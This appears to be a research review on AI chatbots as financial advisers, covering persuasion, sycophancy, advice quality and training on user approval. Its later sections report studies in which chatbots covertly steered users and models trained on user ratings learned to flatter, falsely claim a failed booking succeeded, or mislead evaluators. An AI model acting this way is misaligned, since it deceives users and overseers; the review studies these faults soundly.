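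Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more specific disclosure, though with books instead of investments. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, while others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

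| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Noticed any steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 4.00 | 12% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 27% | 4.19 | 11% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 4.16 | 22% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 4.11 | 40% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 41% | 4.11 | 15% |

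When researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share who did so more than doubled, but satisfaction barely changed. Participants could also swap their book for $1. Those the chatbot had steered were about as likely as the others to keep their book until the researchers told them about the sponsorship. The share who kept it then fell from about 38% to 33%. Participants had rated their satisfaction before learning of the sponsorship, so the ratings could not reflect this reaction.

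The chatbots persuaded people partly by describing other books flatly or adding warnings about them. In Salvi and colleagues' analysis, these descriptions were a better predictor of people choosing the sponsored book than praise for it was. A user who checked everything the chatbot said about the sponsored book might therefore find nothing wrong.

The steered readers may have been right to be satisfied. The sponsored books were picked at random, and every search returned the books closest to the request, so a sponsored book was on average about as suitable as the others. Sponsored investments would be less suitable on average if their providers charged higher fees to recover the cost of promotion. The researchers say they do not know whether their results extend to financial products.

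Participants who saw the warning and labels chose sponsored books about 6 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. They knew which books were sponsored, whereas the investors using the bank's chatbot did not know which fund it favoured. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without realising that the chatbot's description was a sales pitch.

*Disclosure may work better when it reveals how the chatbot intends to persuade.* *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change the opinions of 1,500 people in Britain. Some of them first saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The card reduced the chatbot's influence. The result may not carry over to financial advice, because the chatbot was trying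 to change opinions rather than sell something.

### The cheerful adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found a case where users seemed to prefer the worse adviser. They recruited 64 people through a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant played one of three invented investors, such as a cautious one who wanted a steady income, based on a short written description. A chatbot running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, interviewed them about their preferences, then discussed four companies' shares with them one at a time.

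Participants then ranked the four shares by how much they wanted to invest in them, and the researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's. Their measure was a rank correlation, which for four shares is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/10

where d is the difference between the participant's rank and the expert's rank for each share. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. A participant who swaps two neighbouring shares scores 0.8.

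One group of 29 people used two versions of the chatbot, only one of which used what it had learned in the interview. The average score was 0.31 with this information and 0.11 without it. The personalised version averaged 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it had not, so in the second case the chatbot seems to have steered people towards unsuitable shares. Interviews often went wrong for the investor who was willing to take risks, partly because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares and the chatbot recorded preferences that nobody had expressed.

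The other group, of 31 people, compared two personalities. The researchers told one chatbot to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more anxious. Participants did not know this. Their rankings averaged 0.12 with the extroverted chatbot and 0.26 with the conscientious one, but they were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.5 versus 4.9 out of 7). Among people whose interviews had gone well with both chatbots (only 17, judging by the averages), emotional trust was also higher for the extroverted one (5.2 versus 4.7).

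The evidence that people preferred the extroverted chatbot is stronger than the evidence that its advice was worse. If everyone had ranked the shares at random, individual scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.58, and the averages of two sets of about 30 rankings would typically have differed by about 0.15. The actual difference was 0.14, so it could be chance. People were also more satisfied overall with the extroverted chatbot, at 5.6 compared with 5.3, but that difference could be chance too.

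The transcripts make the finding more believable. The extroverted chatbot used significantly more positive language, and the researchers' reading of the conversations showed that it dwelt on a share's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious chatbot gave a more balanced account, but several participants found it less confident. Clients may well take a balanced account of an investment's risks as a sign that the adviser is unsure.

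### ChatGPT against a professional

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 1,176 participants, who received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional and could earn more by investing well. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were consistently more satisfied with them. The Bayreuth investors also rated chatbots above human advisers.

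People did not expect to feel this way, and most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. Merkle attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which disappears once people see its recommendations. The reluctance of Vanguard's clients to consider a digital service may therefore be a poor guide to how they would rate one after trying it.

Participants' preference for ChatGPT weakened when they saw interim returns on their investments. Merkle argues that these returns distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. The German brokerage clients who returned to their adviser after a lucky gain made a similar mistake. Users of an AI assistant that advises on real savings would see their returns all the time, so ratings given immediately after the advice could be more informative than ratings given months later.

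### Users who look for agreement

A human adviser may cater to a client's beliefs to win or keep the account, and a user can lead a chatbot to cater to theirs. Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *The double-edged mind*, gave 374 people an investment task in which some could use a chatbot, some a search engine and some no source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to invest in the stock market and to stay invested. They also seemed to find investing easier and to be more confident in their choices.

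This is close to what a trusted human adviser does for nervous clients under the peace-of-mind theory, and a chatbot could do it for much less than 1% a year. But the researchers had also led participants to hold certain beliefs, and found that people could use the chatbot to confirm and strengthen them. This could happen even if the chatbot was unbiased, because users could word their questions so that it supported what they wanted to believe. Someone who asks for reasons to buy a technology fund will get them, and may feel better informed afterwards.

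Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how this affects people's choices, with 1,500 participants in 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot flattered users and gave more arguments for the side they leaned towards, but on average its advice moved them away from their first leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not predicted this.

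One possible explanation is that people already know most of the arguments for their own side. Suppose someone inclined to buy shares in their employer can think of three reasons to do so and none against. If a chatbot repeats those three reasons and adds that the person could lose their job and savings together, a count of its arguments would show a bias towards buying, but the only argument new to them is the one against.

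Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found more harm when users wanted approval of their own conduct. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship.

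Both results can be correct, because a person who is unsure what to do may welcome a new argument, while a person in a quarrel has a stake in being right. An investor choosing a first fund resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. An investor who has just lost money on a share they picked themselves, and wants to hear that it will recover, is closer to those in the second study.

### Why the studies disagree about ratings

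The Bayreuth investors gave better advice higher ratings, while the participants who compared two personalities preferred the adviser that seemed to help them less. The results probably differ mainly because the researchers varied different things. In Bayreuth, the two versions of the chatbot had the same model, style and length of reply and differed only in which fund they promoted, so little besides the recommendation and the arguments for it could affect the ratings. Takayanagi and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner, and the more likeable version also gave less balanced information. Real AI assistants differ in both manner and advice, so ratings that compare them can easily favour the more pleasant one.

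The book experiment produced almost equal ratings for a different reason, which was that the persuasive chatbot's recommendations were not systematically worse.

It also matters whether users could check the advice. Any Bayreuth investor with a calculator could have worked out 98 × 0.91 and 94 × 0.97, and those who did would presumably have rated the chatbot lower for recommending the wrong fund. Most financial advice, such as whether a company's shares suit a cautious investor, is harder to check.

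Some of the Bayreuth ratings may reflect whether the chatbot agreed with investors instead of how good its advice was. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund and 36% chose the worse one. The version that recommended the better fund would therefore have scored higher even if investors had rated the chatbot only on whether it agreed with them.

Agreement is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. To produce a difference of 0.33 points by itself, it would have to raise ratings by about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Greubel and colleagues didn't measure that effect directly, but in Schoar and Sun's videos, advice that contradicted people's beliefs lowered the adviser's rating by 0.64 points on a nine-point scale, equivalent to about 0.3 on this one. An effect of that size would account for roughly a quarter of the Bayreuth gap. Comparing ratings from investors who needed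 fund A with ratings from those who needed fund B would give a better estimate, because good advice contradicted most of the first group and agreed with most of the second.

The studies' results also differ less than their conclusions suggest. Takayanagi and colleagues concluded that users could not reliably tell the personalised chatbot from the version that ignored the interview, but users did rate the personalised one higher, at 5.7 out of 7 for overall satisfaction against 5.3. That gap is about 6% of the scale, compared with about 8% in the Bayreuth study. A difference of this size is hard to distinguish from chance with Takayanagi's 29 participants but clear with the roughly 600 in Bayreuth. Both experiments are consistent with quality having a slight effect on ratings, too weak for a small study to detect and easily outweighed by the effect of a cheerful manner.

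## The quality of AI financial advice and its effect on portfolios

The Bayreuth chatbots gave bad advice because researchers had told them to promote the worse fund. Most people who ask AI about money use a general-purpose assistant with no such instruction. Researchers have tested what these assistants recommend, and in one study they matched the recommendations to the trades that followed.

### How many people ask AI about money

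About half of adults in the United States say they have used AI for financial advice or information. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that 48% of roughly 1,000 Americans had done so in the past three months, most often about saving or investing. Randall (2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. In that survey, 49% had used AI for saving or investing in the previous six months, and 21% had used it for product recommendations.

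Figures for people who already invest are higher. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) lists recent surveys that put the share between 54% and 70%, and SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) reports 75%. SoFi sells investment services, so it has an interest in a high number. "Using AI" can mean anything from looking up a term to buying what the assistant recommends.

Self-reported results of AI financial advice are hard to interpret. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Some of them may have followed sound advice just before the market fell. Other respondents may have paid thousands of dollars in unnecessary fees without noticing, and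 would not be counted in the 19%.

### Lifetimes of following the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated what would happen to people who followed an AI assistant's advice throughout their lives. They first asked participants to write three messages to an assistant, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, and whose pay, job losses and investment returns resemble those in American data.

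Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, the messages of a participant with a similar age, income and employment status. The researchers changed the figures in the messages to fit the simulated person. GPT-5.2 replied in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model converted the reply into dollar amounts.

In one case, a participant earning about $75,000 asked how to "go out more" without giving up savings. The researchers assigned the message to a simulated 26-year-old with $24,380 saved and $62,223 in yearly after-tax income. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investments in low-cost index funds and a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 in safe savings and $12,445 in a diversified share fund.

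The researchers judged the results against life cycle theory, economists' standard account of how people should spread their income over a lifetime. According to the theory, people should build up savings while they work, draw on them in bad years and in retirement, and put a smaller share of their money in risky investments as they get older.

GPT-5.2's advice would bring most people closer to this. A third of the participants owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Almost all the simulated people owned shares, and almost all had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. They kept an average of about 65% of their money in shares, and this proportion fell after the age of 45. Individual companies, cryptocurrency, gold and similar assets made up only 2–3% of the savings of those who held them.

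These gains come from following the advice every year. A single round of advice would have raised the proportion of participants who own shares by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers got similar results from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Where the advice fell short

GPT-5.2's advice was worst when people lost their jobs. Simulated income fell by about half, and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar proportion. Under life cycle theory, spending should barely change, because an emergency fund is meant to cover such a gap. GPT-5.2 had advised these people to build up savings, but it advised them to use too little of the money when they needed it.

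GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means selling some of what has risen to restore a portfolio's intended mix. Suppose a client with $100,000 wants 60% of it in shares, and the shares rise by 30%. Shares are now $78,000 of the client's $118,000, or 66%, and the client would have to sell $7,200 of them to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings, so their exposure to risk rose and fell with the market. Real investors undo about half of this drift, according to an earlier study that Choukhmane and colleagues cite.

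The third weakness was too much saving. Life cycle models multiply the value of future satisfaction by a factor, β, for each year of delay, and β is normally a little below 1. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, the researchers needed a β of 1.034, which describes someone who cares more about next year than this one. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Almost nobody in the theoretical model withdrew so little. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high savings target might make sense if people tend to fall short of it, but someone who followed the advice exactly would live more frugally than necessary.

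Better questions fixed some of these problems. When the researchers replaced the participants' messages with a detailed one that listed the person's finances and asked for professional life cycle planning, the drop in spending after a job loss was smaller and β fell to 0.99, but rebalancing did not improve.

The same message could also produce different advice. When the researchers sent each message five times, the recommended proportion of shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is about 9 points. The equivalent gap between human advisers in the Canadian records was 20 points, so the choice of human adviser probably mattered more than the random variation in the AI's answers.

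### Men, women and the questions they ask

Simulated people who used messages written by women had $60,000 (about 4%) less at age 60 than those who used messages written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they hold about 3 percentage points less in shares. Men more often mentioned shares and investment strategies in their messages, while women more often mentioned debt and safe savings products.

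To find out whether GPT-5.2 was responding to these differences or to gender itself, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended 1.50 points less in diversified share funds for messages written by women and labelled as women's than for messages written by men and labelled as men's. The wording accounted for 0.96 points of this gap and the label for 0.54. Adding race in the same way made almost no difference.

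Responding to a client's wording may be good service, since somebody who writes about debt and safe deposits may well want less risk. The effect of the label is harder to defend because the rest of the message was identical. The size of the label's effect across models is also uncertain. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) found no sign of gender discrimination in the portfolios that 32 models produced for 64 invented investors (*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*). Another study that Choukhmane and colleagues cite found a gap of 1.8 points in shares across 33 models.

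Inexperienced users also got advice that left them poorer. Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 less wealth at 60, mostly because GPT-5.2 advised them to save less. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 less. People who know little about finance have trouble recognising bad advice from a human adviser, and with an AI assistant they may also have trouble asking for good advice.

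### Recommendations that depend on one answer

A good adviser considers a client's age, income, debts and plans as well as their attitude to risk. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models do this. They invented 1,000 clients whose traits varied independently, and asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' traits and calculated how much each trait contributed to the predictions.

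They summarised the result in one number:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

where s₁ to sₖ are the k traits' shares of the total contribution. The number is 1 if a single trait decides everything and 1/k if all the traits count equally. For the proportion of shares that GPT-4o recommended, it was 0.78. The sum of the squares cannot exceed the largest share and cannot be less than that share squared, so one trait must have contributed between 78% and 88%.

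The client's stated risk tolerance usually carried the most weight, contributing 57–88% in most of the models. Age and investment horizon mattered far less, and income had little effect. A fictional 62-year-old who needed the money in three years but claimed to enjoy risk could therefore get much the same advice as a 30-year-old who made the same claim. GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, weighted the traits more evenly. Requiring the models to search the web improved diversification but made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

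Ross and Lo acknowledge that no single portfolio is right for a given client, so they measured what the recommendations depended on instead of grading them. By this test, human advisers look worse in one respect. All the client traits in the Canadian records explained only 12% of the differences in how much clients invested in risky assets, while client traits explained about 88% of the differences in the proportion of shares GPT-4o recommended. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's clients were invented, and invented clients differ from one another more sharply than real ones.

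Relying on clients' stated risk tolerance is a problem because it is the trait they are most likely to misjudge, especially after a good year in the market. An assistant that gives clients as much risk as they say they want may please them much as an adviser does by catering to their beliefs.

### Familiar companies

AI models tend to stop recommending index funds when users ask for individual shares. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily share recommendations from several models for *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. The portfolios were poorly diversified and favoured large companies whose shares had recently risen. Media attention was the main factor in the models' choice of companies, and the portfolios did not earn significantly more than comparable shares.

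The University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025) describes a similar bias in answers to more open questions. Researchers asked three models to invest for fictional people, such as a 30-year-old with $10,000 willing to take some risk. The models put about 93% of the money into American companies, compared with 59% in a global index fund. They also favoured technology companies and heavily traded shares, and their portfolios cost more than the index fund. Telling the models to avoid management fees helped only a little. Fieberg and colleagues also found signs of home bias, a preference for investments from the investor's own country, although they judged the advice generally suitable.

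AI looks worse in these studies than in the lifetime simulation, partly because the St. Gallen researchers tested older models. But the simulation could not have detected a preference for American companies, because it offered only one diversified share fund, modelled on the American market.

Recommendations can also change for reasons unrelated to money. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) advises users to write better questions, but Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found that irrelevant pictures affect the answers too. Models shown cheerful images chose a risky investment over a safe one 16.8 percentage points more often. Their estimates of the chance that the risky investment was good barely changed and stayed close to correct, so a user who checked only those estimates would not have noticed the effect.

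### The 57% error rate

In September 2026, news reports said that AI chatbots get most financial questions (57%) wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company whose AI software serves more than 750 financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers cannot rely on chatbots alone.

According to Randall, Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, for a total of 10,890 answers. Topics included pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so a model that gets most things right can still fail most of the time. If an answer needs eight items and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it passes 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time, which happens to match the average pass rate Saturn reported.

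More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3 or 4 in every 100 answers, and outdated rules made up another 2.3%. Saturn found that wrong answers sounded as authoritative as correct ones, which makes invented and outdated rules more dangerous than omissions. Only 12% of answers passed on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The best model, a paid version of Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of all questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%.

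Which?, a British consumer organisation, marked free AI tools more leniently on 15 money questions, giving up to 20 points for each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. In a broader test of six tools on 40 questions, it still concluded that they often make mistakes and sometimes give risky advice.

Saturn's figure is therefore good evidence that people should check what a chatbot tells them about a tax allowance, but it is weak evidence of how well chatbots choose investments, because a chatbot can leave out a pension deadline and still recommend a cheap index fund. Without a score for human advisers on the same questions, the figure also can't show whether chatbots or advisers are more reliable. ASIC's analysts failed 39% of the human advice they reviewed in 2012, but they used a different standard.

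### What investors did after they started asking

Baldinger's study links investors' conversations with an AI assistant to the trades they made afterwards. The data come from Mezzi, an American wealth management platform that in November 2024 introduced an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, puts the number of questions and answers at 70,000. Gupta supervised the research. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor but has no financial interest in the company.

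Customers started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare those who had started with those who had not. Suppose one customer starts in March and another in September. Between February and April, index funds rise from 33% to 43% of the first customer's purchases and from 33% to 35% of the second's. Market changes affected both customers, so they can explain 2 points of the first customer's 10-point rise, and the other 8 are attributed to the assistant. Using this kind of comparison across the platform, Baldinger found that the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta reports that this was an increase of about 23%, which implies a starting level of about 33%.

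The comparison works only if the two customers would otherwise have changed in the same way. Gupta reports that trends did not differ before people adopted the assistant, and that the increase appeared in the first month and was still there nine months later. But someone might open the assistant because they have just decided to tidy up their investments, and earlier trends would not reveal that.

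Mezzi provided a second test when it rewrote its assistant's standing instructions in December 2025 to encourage it to name specific investments, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers recommending a particular purchase rose from 18% to 33%, then dropped to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. Customers did not choose when the instructions changed, so their own intentions are a less likely explanation for the shift in purchases, though year-end trading may have contributed. The result also shows how much power the company has over what customers buy, which it could have used to push expensive funds.

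### What better diversification was worth

Baldinger measured the benefit by return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. A common way to calculate it is

return loss = S × σ − μ

where μ is the portfolio's expected return above the safe rate, σ is its standard deviation, and S is the expected return that a well-diversified portfolio offers for each unit of risk. For the Boston researchers' client with 30% in an employer's shares, S is 0.3, σ is about 24.3 and μ is 6 points, which gives the cost of about 1.3 points a year that they estimated.

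Using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified customers. For the Boston client, a reduction of 0.43 points is equivalent to cutting the standard deviation from 24.3 to about 22.9. For someone with $1 million invested, the same reduction is worth $4,300 a year in expected return at the same level of risk. Return loss is calculated from expected returns, so a lucky year does not affect it. It does not include the savings from cheaper funds, which Gupta says customers also bought.

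Mezzi's customers were unusual. They are typically between 40 and 70 with a net worth above $1 million, according to its chief executive in *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026). They had also chosen to connect their accounts to a platform that shared their holdings with the assistant. People were more likely to follow answers that referred to their own portfolios, so a free chatbot without information about a user's investments may have less influence. Many users of free chatbots also have too little saved for diversification to matter much, and would gain more from an emergency fund.

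Within ten trading days, customers acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. This figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some customers would have bought anyway. The advice was also narrow, with 54% of the recommendations going to one Vanguard fund that holds the whole American stock market. The fund is cheap and diversified, but it excludes foreign stocks.

### Do assistants only echo their users?

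The increase in index funds is evidence that AI assistants don't merely agree with users, a possibility Baldinger considered. If they did, an investor who liked picking shares would become more determined to pick them after the conversation. Customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. Choukhmane and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2's advice.

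| Subject | Users' messages that mentioned it | GPT-5.2's answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready cash, such as an emergency fund | 6% | 84% |
| High-yield savings accounts | 3.5% | 59% |
| Bonds | 10% | 55% |
| US government debt | 1% | 40% |

Gupta suspects that the assistants' preference for index funds comes from online forums for Vanguard enthusiasts. If so, the assistants are repeating a popular opinion from their training text that happens to match the professional consensus. This would also explain why they favour much-discussed companies when a user asks for individual shares.

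Users still influence the advice they get. The most common subjects in participants' messages were broadly the most common in GPT-5.2's answers too. The difference between men and women in recommended holdings of single companies and cryptocurrency came entirely from what they wrote. Investors can also override good advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from another AI investment adviser that customers who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted results.

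Some evidence suggests that users reward accuracy. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform, according to a summary by HEC Paris. Answers with more accurate trading signals received more positive feedback, and their users were more likely to continue. But if an accurate signal is one that the share price later bears out, users may have been pleased to make money, like the German brokerage clients who came back after a gain. Such feedback would favour correct short-term predictions over advice to hold an index fund for thirty years, which gives users few occasions to be pleased by a gain.

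## Training and choosing AI assistants by user approval

Approval has more influence on an AI assistant than on a human adviser, because developers use it to change how the assistant behaves. They can train the assistant on many thousands of user ratings, then test several versions and release the one users like best.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters or ordinary users see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer by how much it predicts people will like it. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

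Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this process can magnify a slight preference among raters. In a widely used type of reward model, the scores of answers A and B satisfy

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training then multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

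Suppose a user who holds only a technology fund asks whether to buy more of it. Before training, the assistant is equally likely to agree or to recommend diversifying. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The trained assistant then agrees 60% of the time if β is 1, like the raters, 88% of the time if β is 5, and 98% of the time if β is 10. If 60% of raters had instead preferred the advice to diversify, the same training would have made that advice almost certain. Under heavy training (large β), the direction of the raters' preference therefore matters more than its size.

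Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that accept users' mistakes, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Accepting the mistake earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Having a model write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement with users on those questions and reduced it on the others.

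Human raters seem to prefer agreement only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human choices between two answers. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was common when the user was right, so raters often had good reason for it.

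Preferences differed most when the user was wrong. For false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Raters recruited in five countries for another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The researchers conclude that training on human feedback does not generally lead assistants to flatter users. It can on some subjects and with some raters, and strong training would magnify the effect in those cases.

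### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

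OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

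User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model that has just learned to win approval, because sycophancy and real improvements both raise the score.

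OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In its first account, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help with advice that users soon regret, such as an angry message to a friend. It would help less with retirement savings, because clients of costly advisers often stay satisfied for years.

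Another team reached a similar view of thumbs-up data after working on a chatbot for social conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs-up clicks were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users often rewarded a concrete answer but not the earlier question that had clarified what they wanted. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. The team kept the predictions only as an extra score for choosing training examples.

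Training a financial assistant directly on such data would do little to teach it to ask about a user's debts before recommending a fund. Leaving out debts was one of the faults ASIC found in poor human advice.

Some developers now replace part of the human feedback with written principles that another AI model applies. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's assistant, Claude, what they should do. About 11% of them, roughly 4,000, concerned personal finance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations. The rates were much higher for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), which suggests that the rate for finance was closer to the average.

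Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users put pressure on Claude. The model produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published principles. In a test on difficult real conversations, the next model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says much else changed between the two models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training alone.

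Graders that follow written principles can also reward agreement, depending on the principles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI grader favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained a small model twice, once with grading instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that played it down. The models trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, but a company that wants a "supportive" financial assistant could easily write such instructions without meaning to encourage bad advice.

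### Experiments on training for approval

Researchers had produced similar failures on purpose before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking system failed. The user could see only the assistant's messages, and admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

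In another setting, users described harmful habits, and only 2% of them would reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage that 2% and to give everyone else proper advice. A firm that looked at average satisfaction, or even read a few dozen conversations, could easily miss this. A financial assistant with the same flaw would give most users sound advice but encourage risky share purchases among the few who reward such encouragement.

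Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little in that second setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Simulated users gave all the ratings, and the researchers designed some of these users to reward bad answers, so the study shows what training with such users can do but doesn't measure how common they are.

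In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge whether a model had answered a question about a long story correctly, or ten minutes to check a computer program it had written. After RLHF, they accepted between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

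The experiment had serious faults, however, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The model in training saw such a short extract that it could not have answered about 86–88% of the questions. When the critics supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, without the human judges. They still accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

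One fault in the experiment was that raters judged answers about a story without seeing most of it, but financial clients are often in a similar position. The analogy has limits, because when the critics hid most of the story again but kept their other changes, the newer model learned little and did not become more misleading. Training on approval seems most likely to improve advice when raters can check it, and the outcome is uncertain when they cannot.

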